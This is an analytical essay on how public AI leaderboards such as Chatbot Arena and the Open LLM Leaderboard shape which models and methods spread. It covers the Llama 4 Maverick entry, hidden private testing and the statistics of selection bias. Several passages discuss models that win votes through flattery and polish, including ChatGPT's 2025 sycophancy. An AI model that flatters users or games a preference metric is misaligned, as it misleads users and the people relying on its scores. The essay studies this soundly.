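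After each step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the highest accumulated payoff founds a new lab, which inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million steps each time. When effort could vary and power could not, effort fell sharply and false discoveries multiplied. When power could vary instead, it rose until labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested.

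Each lab in the simulation keeps the methods it was founded with, so none responds to the incentive, and none cheats. The careless labs leave more successors, much as longer-necked giraffes left more offspring without stretching their necks.

Smaldino and McElreath then let labs check one another's results, and a lab whose finding failed a check lost 100 times the credit it had gained from that finding. Effort still collapsed. Making half of all studies replications slowed the decline but did not change where it ended. Careful labs could now earn more credit on average, but the labs with the most credit were careless ones that had escaped detection, and these top labs founded the new ones.

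One of these runs contained a programming error. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that the simulated labs in the original had never used their inherited replication rates. With the error fixed, replication briefly took over almost completely because the model's journals always accept replications. It then declined as careless new research became more rewarding. The main result held, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the mistake in a correction to the original article.

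The evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement even though statisticians had been calling for higher power since 1962. But the reviews don't show that methods got worse, which is what happens in the simulation.

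### How far the parallel goes

Like these labs, AI developers copy whatever succeeded, and part of what counts as success is a score that outsiders can easily read. A team can release its highest-scoring variant without knowing why it scored well. If flattery raised the score, the next model starts from a more flattering one, even if everyone on the team dislikes flattery.

Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if lower effort raises output. Developers can meet the first condition by leaving low-scoring private variants unpublished. The second condition fits AI less well, because carelessness lets a lab in the simulation publish more, whereas a developer that neglects its model's reasoning will probably lose votes. Restyling answers may take less effort than improving them, but better answers still raise a model's Arena score. The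 table of ten variants is therefore a better guide to AI than the simulated collapse.

Another difference is that the simulated labs have no customers to complain when a discovery doesn't work. A company that uses a chatbot to draft contracts will eventually find out whether they hold up. Goedecke recalls that many people considered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models the best available for most of 2024, although they did poorly on Arena. His explanation is that a visitor comparing two answers may prefer the padded one, but someone trying to fix a program chooses the model that gets it fixed fastest. This counts against both Arena's value as a measure of usefulness and the idea that Arena alone decides which models succeed.

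The time scales also differ. A simulated lab lives for about 100 steps, so a million steps is roughly 10,000 lifetimes, while public chatbot rankings have existed since 2023. But AI developers deliberately imitate the leaders, and Smaldino and McElreath note that copying the successful would speed up the process.

The AI case is worse in one way, because replication helps less. A false discovery in science tends to fail when another lab repeats the study, which at least slows the decline. Repeating an Arena test exposes a variant that scored well by luck, but not one that scored well by flattery, since flattery that pleased one group of voters will probably please the next.

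None of this makes decline inevitable. Some journals had begun to accept negative results, so Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) revisited the assumption that such results go unpublished. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, they argued that reforms of this kind can hold back the selection of poor research. The equivalent for a leaderboard would be to publish the score of every variant tested.

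### Surge AI's attack on Arena

The angriest version of the critics' case comes from Surge AI, a competitor that sells expert review of AI output and has launched a rival ranking, Antidote, in which specialists grade the answers. Surge AI therefore gains if developers stop trusting Arena, but its argument still deserves an answer.

The argument is roughly that people visit Arena for free access to the best models and vote in return. They skim both answers for two seconds, check nothing and click on whichever looks better. The easiest way to win is therefore to write more, add headings and emojis, and flatter the user. Executives demand a higher rank, so researchers work on how answers look instead of on intelligence, and models across the field increasingly produce confident nonsense. As evidence, Surge reports that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed, and it blames the pursuit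 of Arena rank for ChatGPT's period of sycophancy in 2025. On this view, Arena's statistical corrections can't help because the votes themselves are worthless.

The two seconds seem to be a figure of speech, since Surge gives no measurements of how long voters take. Chen and colleagues found rising standards among voters, so some are evidently paying attention. Several commenters also objected in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a discussion of Surge's post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One said he tests models on niche subjects he knows well. These commenters are anonymous and probably not typical, but the bored clicker Surge describes is probably not typical either.

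Voters who click at random narrow the gaps between models but, given enough votes, don't change their order. Suppose 60% of voters click at random and the rest pick the better model's answer 80% of the time. The better model then wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 62% of battles. A shared preference, such as one for longer answers, doesn't cancel out, so Surge's complaint about lazy voters is much weaker than its complaint about what they like.

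Arena can reply that it sets out to measure what people like. It asks visitors which answer suits their needs, and someone who wants a joke or a bedtime story doesn't need factual accuracy. This argument works well for jokes but badly for an example from Surge AI, in which a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer gave a plan with tables, and the losing one explained that the goal was impossible. The plan probably didn't serve the user's needs, even if the user liked it.

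Both LMArena and its critics support the claim that developers follow Arena. LMArena itself claims to have influence, and Surge quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that teams focusing on Arena had ended up with models that were better on Arena rather than better overall. But developers can also choose to rely on other measures. After the Llama 4 affair, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that one had to be careful with such benchmarks and that Meta would "index primarily on the products". He had an obvious reason to play down a ranking on which the released model had done badly. Still, Meta can see how people use its products and has good reason to consider that.

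Surge is only partly right that statistics can't fix the votes. Goedecke reports that when Arena introduced style control, which corrects for length and formatting, Anthropic's models moved up and those of OpenAI and xAI moved down. But style control can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. Headings are easy to count, but detecting an invented restaurant requires somebody to look for it, which Surge says one of Antidote's raters, who lived in the area, did.

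Antidote's raters grade answers in their own fields, to questions from their own past, and may spend hours on one response. That should make polish count for less, but it also makes each rating expensive. In the example with closely matched variants, if only the weight on polish changes, from 0.5 to 0.1, polish rises by 0.15 instead of 0.69, and quality by 0.38 instead of 0.34. If expert ratings are so scarce that the variance from luck quadruples, quality rises by only 0.21, less than it did with the less careful raters. An expert panel would therefore select less flattering variants, but it would need many ratings to select better ones than the crowd does.

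## How far public rankings decide which models and methods survive

Sceptics think public rankings have little influence on which models succeed. A company that wants a chatbot for its product compares prices, tries several models on its own work and keeps the one that does the job. Developers watch their revenue and run their own trials on users. If good models also tend to rank highly, sceptics argue, it is because the same qualities please voters and customers, and the market would have found those models anyway.

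Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he used every day, was 20th on Arena in April 2025. That month it was first on OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between developers' models. OpenRouter's customers had put 1.21 trillion tokens (word fragments) through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 1.04 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 503 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Goedecke recalls a similar mismatch in 2024, when GPT-4o-mini outranked Claude on Arena until the site corrected for style, although he thought GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse.

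Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, proposed OpenRouter's usage table as an alternative ranking. Its customers use models for real work, run private tests and have good reason to choose well, so their choices reflect both capability and cost. Karpathy thought the service still had too few users and too narrow a range of uses. Willison added that one large customer could distort the table by switching models. The table counts tokens, so it also favours models used for long jobs, such as working through a large program. If customers start consulting the table before choosing a model, the leaders may stay on top partly because they are already there.

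Claude's success shows that a model can win customers without a high overall rank on Arena. But customers may have relied on other public scores, such as coding tests. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming, and the models' ranking varied with the type of prompt. A model can therefore have a modest overall rank and still do very well on the work its customers pay for.

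### Predicting success and causing it

"Leaderboards matter" can mean that a high score predicts success, that it causes success, or that developers act as if it causes success. Sceptics deny that scores cause much success, but they can accept that scores predict it.

A ranking's ability to predict adoption is weak evidence that it influences adoption. Suppose a model's quality correlates at 0.7 with both its score and its adoption, and nothing else connects score and adoption. The two will then correlate at 0.49 even if no customer has ever looked at the ranking. A correlation of about 0.5 therefore wouldn't show whether the ranking had any influence.

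Whether scores cause a model's success or only predict it matters to anyone who wants to reform the rankings. Removing a bias from the scores gives readers better information either way, but it affects the next generation of models only if scores help determine which models get money and imitators. The Price equation can't distinguish these cases, because the covariance between a model's score and its number of descendants can be the same in both.

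A company that releases whichever of its variants scored highest on Arena lets Arena's voters choose which one to release, even if its customers never look at the ranking.

### How eight researchers chose their models

For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin asked computer scientists how they choose language models. They recruited eight people through the University of Waterloo in Canada and participants' contacts: five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. Three worked on natural language processing, two on how people interact with computers, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants described how they had last chosen a model and whether a leaderboard had ever influenced a decision. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, and each participant could correct a written summary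 of their interview.

Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on other people's recommendations when choosing a model, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. One NLP researcher estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their use. A systems researcher had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Five participants took cost into account. Participants tended to reuse a model in later projects once they had found one that was good enough.

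The paradox in the title is that people distrust rankings but still use them as "weak priors" to shorten the list of models to try. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this attitude to all eight participants, which is hard to reconcile with five of them having barely heard of leaderboards. In the study's tally of what participants said, only three used a leaderboard as a filter, and the paradox is probably a fair description of those three.

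Rankings can indirectly influence people who rely on colleagues, because the colleagues may have consulted one. Suppose 5% of people choose from a leaderboard, 5% test the models themselves, and the other 90% copy someone who has already chosen. Every chain of copying starts with someone who either read the leaderboard or ran a test, so on average half of all choices trace back to the leaderboard, although only 5% of people read it. Interviews can't measure this effect, because the people at the end of a chain don't know where the recommendation started.

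Rankings affected some participants more directly through academic publishing. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the highest-scoring models. One participant said reviewers had asked why a paper didn't use a larger model, which the university's computing budget couldn't have covered. The participants from human–computer interaction and from systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Even in NLP, researchers didn't always follow the rankings. One looked for areas that the leaderboards covered poorly, and another said that people were still using the architecture of the first two Llama models.

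The study covers eight people from one academic network, so it can show that some people choose in a certain way, but not how common that is. It also leaves out corporate buyers and the teams that train the leading models, whose decisions probably matter most for selection.

### Which tests survive

A method can succeed on a shared test only if researchers keep using that test, so their choice of tests also matters. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied this choice with data from Papers With Code, a largely volunteer-edited catalogue of machine-learning papers, datasets and results. For 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, they measured how evenly researchers spread their work over the available datasets.

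Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If papers on a task use n datasets, and xᵢ is the number of times they use dataset i, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 when researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they use only one of them. A task with five datasets, one used 68 times and the others 8 times each, has a corrected value of 0.60.

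That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Researchers had alternatives, since 62.5% of the datasets used in the median task had been created for it, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of use. Only about 7% of image generation papers used a dataset designed for that task. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

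When a field concentrates on a few datasets, they reward the same traits in nearly every competing method. If they favour a trait by accident, no other test is popular enough to correct the mistake. But the figures don't show that competition for high scores caused this concentration. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers need common tests to compare their results, and that only rich institutions can afford to build some kinds of dataset.

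The trend was weaker in NLP, where even its direction depended on the statistical model. The data also end in 2020, before the public chatbot rankings existed. More recent figures from a different field show no such convergence. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey of 143 papers on general-purpose models for geographic data, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.51, with no steady rise after 2023. More than a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks, and the number of benchmarks used in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. No single ranking can determine which methods survive in such a field, because none covers most of the candidates.

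### Family trees on Hugging Face

Many developers publish open models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and can state there which model a new one came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels, a partial record of descent, to draw family trees from the site's 1.86 million models. Some trees span nearly 40 generations. The tree that starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, has 147 members over five generations. Granite's 18 direct descendants were five fine-tunes (versions with further training) and 13 quantizations (compressed copies). Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own.

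Laufer and colleagues compared related models by their metadata, such as licence, language and task, which they treated as roughly analogous to DNA. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

Random copying errors wouldn't produce that pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 traits, and ten change at random in each of two children. Each child differs from the parent in ten traits, and the children differ from each other in nearly twenty. If the same ten changes occur in both children, they still differ from the parent in ten traits but not from each other. The similarity between siblings therefore suggests that developers tend to change the same things in the same direction.

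Derived models tended to have more permissive licences than their parents, even where this may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Multilingual models gave rise to models that listed only English, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. In the Price equation, these are differences between parents and descendants rather than differences in how many descendants a model has. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain them. Shared software may also explain part of the pattern, since about 30% of the derived models had documentation with wording such as "automatically generated".

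The analysis didn't use benchmark scores, so it can't show whether high-ranking models have more descendants. But it shows that some very successful models succeeded without language-model rankings. FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, had the most direct descendants, and the most downloaded model was a detector of sexually explicit pictures.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face also ranked open language models on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which put every entry through the same automatic tests. Someone looking for a model to fine-tune could sort the table and download the top model from the same site. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the leaderboard as probably the largest public database of such results. In July 2025, four months after it closed to new entries, it was still the largest "Space" (the site's name for an interactive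 page) on Hugging Face, with about 13,300 likes.

These figures show that the leaderboard was popular, but not that people used it to choose their models. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024), which pools many benchmarks, took its language models from the leaderboard but ranked the candidates by downloads rather than by leaderboard score, because many entries were poorly documented and therefore unreliable.

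Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they include automatic retrievals by software. Among the 66,909 Hugging Face models in *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36. In *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), the number of applications on the site that used a model correlated more strongly with its likes (0.66) than with its downloads (0.29). A study that relied on downloads alone might miss a real effect of the leaderboard or mistake automatic traffic for an effect.

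*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that a few models account for most of the use. Even if a higher leaderboard rank increased the average model's use, we could infer little from that about how those few became popular.

Leaderboards could have a particularly strong influence on merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several models without further training. Merging takes little compute, so someone who only wants a high score can try many combinations and submit the best. But Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of descent. Even if developers made every merge to rank highly, this would explain only a small part of the family trees. None of these figures relates a model's rank to its later downloads, fine-tunes or merges, so it is plausible but unproven that the Open LLM Leaderboard drove them.

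### How direct preference optimization spread

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of preference training, spread very quickly, and leaderboards probably helped. In the older method, a developer collected pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, trained a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and trained the chatbot by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model. DPO removes the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

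It does so with the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that Arena uses for its scores, except that the competitors are now two answers to the same prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the chatbot gave answer y before training, and p(y) the probability it gives that answer now. The strength of an answer is

s(y) = (p(y) / p₀(y))^β,

where β is a positive number chosen by the developer, and the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is

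P = s(preferred) / (s(preferred) + s(rejected)).

Training adjusts the chatbot to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. With β = 0.5, if the preferred answer has become four times as likely and the rejected one is unchanged, their strengths are 2 and 1, so the predicted chance of choosing the preferred answer is two in three. With β = 0.1, the preferred answer would have to become 1,024 times as likely to give the same prediction. A smaller β lets the chatbot move further from its starting point.

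The formula works because the older method has a known ideal solution. This solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward and β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one therefore determines its reward, up to a constant. That constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared.

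In *Lecture 6* of his course on preference training, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce the older method when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023. People needed until about autumn to find suitable data and settings. Then Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and other models trained with DPO opened "the floodgates" for research on such methods.

DPO became popular after working models appeared, several months after the paper. Public rankings may have helped, because people who hadn't tried the new models could see how they scored. Arena's readers could also see the method's name in the listing for "Tulu 2 DPO 70B". It is plausible that developers came to DPO through the rankings, but nobody has measured how many did.

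Lambert is listed among the creators of the Open LLM Leaderboard, but he mainly credits other causes for DPO's popularity. DPO was simple because it needed no reward model, generated no answers during training, and had a core of a few lines of code. A free dataset called UltraFeedback supplied preferences labelled by a strong model, so small groups didn't have to pay people to compare answers. These advantages would have attracted users even without a leaderboard, provided the resulting models were reasonably good.

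Lambert now thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use better methods. Yet Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 both used some form of DPO in late 2025. DPO has lasted partly because it is cheap and easy to run, which suggests that a method's survival doesn't depend only on whether it can produce a top-ranked model.

Lambert thinks that the choice between DPO and its many variants matters far less than the base model and the data. A high score for a model trained with DPO is therefore weak evidence for DPO. Developers who copy the whole recipe because the model scored well may spread a method that contributed little to the score.

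### Developers who act on the score

There is better evidence that developers act as if rankings matter than that rankings decide which models survive. Developers quote public scores in launch announcements and test unreleased versions on Arena, and Meta entered a special variant of Llama 4. Preparing and testing these versions takes work, so developers evidently expect some benefit from ranking high.

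A high public ranking might only bring publicity. A company could use private tests to choose which model to release, then look for a flattering public score to put in the announcement. The ranking would help sell the model without affecting how it behaves. A ranking selects between variants only if a higher score makes the developer release a different version or continue with a different training method. Outsiders could check whether this happens if a company published its candidates, their public and private scores, and the reasons for its choice.

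The evidence on investors is thinner. Willison writes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. He infers this from Arena's prominence and names no investor or deal. Venture capitalists can also look at a company's revenue and staff, which may well matter more than its rank. Measuring the effect of rank would require comparing companies with similar revenue and staff but different ranks.

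### How to test whether rankings cause success

The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, so comparing models released before and after that date could show whether ranking affected downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, uses monthly download figures that Hugging Face supplied for six large organisations, including Meta, Qwen and Mistral AI. The figures run from November 2023 to 10 July 2025, almost four months after the closure. The leaderboard's testing software is public, so researchers could still score models released too late to be ranked. If a high rank brought downloads, scores should predict downloads less well for the unranked models than for the ranked ones.

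The timing of the closure makes this test harder to interpret. The organisers closed the leaderboard because its six benchmarks no longer measured what newer models could do, so people may have stopped relying on it before it closed. The large organisations in the data also have many other ways to publicise a model. A high rank would probably help unknown developers more, but their downloads are harder to trace. Hugging Face shows the public only a running total for each model, so *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* relies on its own daily record, which began in September 2024.

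A change in how a ranking calculates its scores would be better evidence of how rank affects use, because it moves models up or down without changing the models themselves. Arena made such a change in 2024 when it introduced style control. Researchers could compare use of each model in the weeks before and after. If use grew by 30% for models that rose and by 20% for models that kept their places, the estimated effect of the higher rank would be about 10 percentage points. The comparison would have to exclude models whose price changed or whose developers released a new version in those weeks. Llama 4's fall in the ranking was much larger but would be less useful, because customers may have reacted to the scandal rather than to the rank.

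Another test could use two models whose scores differ by less than their margin of error, since luck in the latest votes can make them swap places from one week to the next. Researchers could compare how many new users each model attracts in weeks when it ranks first and weeks when it ranks second. The model and its brand stay the same, so a consistent advantage in the weeks at the top would be hard to explain except by the rank itself. Without such an advantage, sceptics would be right about first place, though a fall to 20th might still put customers off.

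## How far private testing and selective reporting distort published scores

Developers can influence what a ranking shows because they decide which models to enter and which results to quote. The best-known example is Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025, which led to a long argument about how many points a developer can gain this way.

### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

On 5 April 2025, Meta publicly released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It announced an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place, and mentioned that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. Arena listed that version as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The downloadable Maverick was a different model, and within days some users noticed that its answers were shorter and plainer than the ones on Arena.

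Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could read the answers. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as Arena expected developers to. The downloadable Maverick came 32nd when Arena added it to the ranking.

Arena's complaint was about labelling. Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had also tested 27 unreleased variants on the site before the launch. Readers of the ranking in early April therefore could not have known how many variants Meta had tried before publishing a score.

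### Counting unreleased models

Singh and colleagues found the private variants by asking models to identify themselves. From January to March 2025, their script collected 5,864 battles on Arena, about 150 a day, and opened most of them with the question "Who are you?" A model codenamed "kronus" answered that it was Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers used such answers to trace 64 unreleased models to ten developers, but could not identify another 14. Meta had 27 on the main ranking, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for models that read images. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had almost no effect on the scores.

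Models can be wrong about who made them. Some of LMArena's own experimental models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers reassigned them to LMArena because of their codenames. For two of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, the only evidence is one answer from each model. But LMArena's reply, which disputes six of the study's claims, does not dispute the count of 27.

The two sides disagree about whether the testing was fair. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena answers that it published its policy on 1 March 2024, that any developer can test models, and that large laboratories test more because they build more. It adds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and eight of the study's thirteen authors worked for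 the company or its research arm. Singh and colleagues began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few battles. They say Cohere had never tested privately before the study, so most of the nine models LMArena counted were probably tested as part of it.

The researchers saw no private variants from academic groups and infer that Arena had told only certain developers about private testing. That inference is weak, since academic groups also build fewer versions of their models. The evidence that private testing began earlier is also circumstantial. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook the lead on the 21st. Google is unlikely to have developed a new model in that week, so it had probably been testing several at once. That doesn't show how many it tested or whether it hid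 any scores.

Both sides agree that a developer could test many variants and publish the result of only one. This is the fact that matters most for the scores. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick seems to have been an exception.

### How many points luck is worth

Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model. Their true strengths are equal, so any difference between their scores is luck. On average, the highest score will exceed the truth by

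gain = σ × m(N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score and m(N) is the expected highest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The second factor grows slowly: it is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

LMArena estimates that private testing adds about 11 points to a model's score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the 50 tested variants are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 11 points then implies that the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points.

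Singh and colleagues calculate the noise from the voting itself. A vote between two equal models is like a coin flip, so after n votes the win rate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. With 3,000 votes, that is 0.91 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Arena points, so the noise comes to

σ = 347/√3,000 ≈ 6.3 points.

For 50 identical copies, they estimate a gain of 17.7 points. But they approximate m(N) by √(2 ln N), which is 2.80 for 50 copies. The exact value is 2.25, which gives a gain of 14.3 points.

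Ties could explain why LMArena's figure is still lower. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so it moves a score less than a win or a loss. If about 40% of votes were ties or "both are bad", the noise would fall from 6.3 to 4.9 points and the gain from 14.3 to 11.

| Identical copies tested | Expected maximum, m(N) | Gain if noise is 4.9 points | Gain if noise is 6.3 points | Gain if noise is 11 points |
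|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 14 | 25 |

On luck alone, then, the two sides are only a few points apart. The last column applies to scores with roughly a thousand votes. A ten-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, which no visitor would notice. When scores are close, ten points can still move a model up a place or two. In late November 2026, they would have moved Meta's Muse Wonder from fourth place to second.

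LMArena is right that this kind of gain disappears as new votes come in. The speed depends on how many of the old votes stay in the average. If a variant won its private test with a score based on 3,000 votes that was 11 points too high by luck, about 5.5 of those points remain after another 3,000 votes. After 24,000 new votes, roughly what Gemini 4 Argon collected in six weeks in autumn 2026, about 1.2 points remain.

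But a score attracts the most attention at launch. At the time of the dispute, Arena announced a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so a launch score could be based entirely on the votes used to choose that variant. With 2,000 votes each and no ties, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 16 points too high.

### One model entered twice

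In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered the same version of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that reads images, under two names. They didn't tell Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1052, with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points, and the other scored 1069, with a margin of 19 to 23. Four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the margins of error it had given them, and that the two intervals overlap. The current version of the study includes the margins. LMArena quotes slightly different scores, 1069 and 1054, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

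If these are 95% intervals, as is usual on Arena, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 15. Two identical models would then score at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time, so LMArena is right that the result is not evidence of a fault in the scoring. Singh and colleagues are also right that a developer could have published the higher score and gained four places without improving the model. Publishing the higher of two such scores adds about 6 points on average.

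They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Both were candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some internal tests. One scored 1097, with a margin of error of 25 to 29 points, and the other 1059, with a margin of 18 to 23. Nine models ranked between them. Two equally strong models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the first version. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that percentage suggests, because the researchers say they are showing "the extreme ends" of the scores the two models obtained.

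This experiment is closer to what developers do, since they have little reason to test 27 copies of the same file. However, it covers only one pair of models from one company.

### When the variants really differ

The study's largest estimates come from a simulation in which the variants have different true strengths. If those strengths have a standard deviation of τ, the best variant's expected lead over the average one is

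lead = √(τ² + σ²) × m(N).

A share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is luck, and the rest is a lasting difference in how much voters like the variants.

The current text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two incompatible results for this simulation. In a summary box, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but in the main text and an appendix, testing 20 variants adds only about 50. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first result and about 27 to produce the second. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version, since the detailed description supports the smaller one. Neither the conference abstract by Singh and colleagues nor the slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues give a figure in points.

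LMArena's objection applies to both figures. The researchers chose the spread of strengths, and that choice almost entirely determines the size of the gain. A spread of 5 points would have given a gain of about 15 points for 20 variants, even with noise of 6.3 points. The Aya Vision 32B trial is the study's only real evidence about the spread, and its one pair of scores is compatible with any spread from about 6 points upwards.

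An example in the study's appendix shows that the two sides are measuring different things. It assumes 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, and puts the "bias" at about 56 points. The exact expected maximum is 47 points, of which only about 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as selection bias and are right that it never vanishes, however many votes are collected. LMArena counts only the luck and is also right that this part vanishes with enough votes.

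Whether the other 43 points are a distortion depends on what the reader wants to know. A buyer choosing between two released models wants to know which one people prefer, so it doesn't matter how many others the developer rejected. But the ranking misleads a reader who takes it as a comparison of the companies' abilities. In another of the study's simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger one because it can test several variants while its rival enters only one. The rival may have had an equally popular variant but picked a different one because it had no Arena votes to guide the choice.

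Llama 4 fits this account better than one based on luck. Even a lucky gain of 16 points would have raised it only a few places, rather than thirty. Voters preferred the experimental Maverick's answers to those of the downloadable version, and more votes would have confirmed this. The score was misleading because readers took it for the downloadable model's score.

These calculations also assume that the developer built all its variants before seeing any results. If Meta used the scores of early variants to design later ones, it could have fitted its models to voters' preferences much more closely than a single round of selection would allow. It could also have mistaken lucky scores for real improvements and based later variants on them. The codenames don't show the order in which Meta made its models or what it changed between them.

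### Related variants and crowded tables

The formula for luck assumes that each variant's luck is independent. This is roughly true on Arena, where different visitors ask each variant different questions. On a static benchmark, all the variants answer the same questions, so similar variants share much of their luck, as similar ImageNet models do, and each extra variant adds less to the chance of a lucky score.

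Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out how much less. They ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being evidence that any of its models was better. They divide the lead by its standard error. If the developer tested only one model, a result above 1.64 is enough at the 5% level. If it tested k equally good variants, none better than the rival, the chance that the best one exceeds a threshold c is

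P = 1 − E[Φ((c − √r × G)/√(1 − r))^k].

Here r is the correlation between the variants' leads, G is the luck they share (a standard normal variable), and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a given G, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so raising Φ to the power k gives the chance that all of them stay below c. E averages this chance over G. As r approaches 1, the variants have practically the same luck, so testing more of them makes almost no difference.

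Twenty-seven independent tries would raise the required threshold from 1.64 to about 2.9. In Yang and Chen's illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, which puts the threshold between about 2.3 and 2.8. Treating the variants as independent therefore exaggerates the problem, but the 1.64 threshold, which ignores them, is too low in every scenario.

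The range is wide because the correlation is hard to determine, even for models that anyone can test. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and gave them two tests, one with 14,042 questions on many subjects and one with 1,319 mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two variants was about 0.90 across all questions together, but only 0.46 when the two test results were averaged, as on a leaderboard. Averaging gives the tests equal weight, and the shorter mathematics test has much more random error. It accounted for 91% of the variance in the combined score, and the variants' results on it were less correlated. The combined score's correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole subjects in the longer test, rather than single questions, as the unit of random variation.

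They then checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked directly above one from a different developer. Even assuming that nobody had tested any hidden variants, only three of these leads passed the test, so allowing for hidden variants could remove statistical support from at most those three.

The reason is that nearly 400 models were crowded into the table, and the typical lead over the next one was only 0.17 standard errors. If all the gaps were about that size, a model would have to be roughly ten places above another before the difference became clear. The top and bottom of the table were much further apart than that, so the ranking as a whole wasn't meaningless, but moving up one place was usually no evidence that a model was better.

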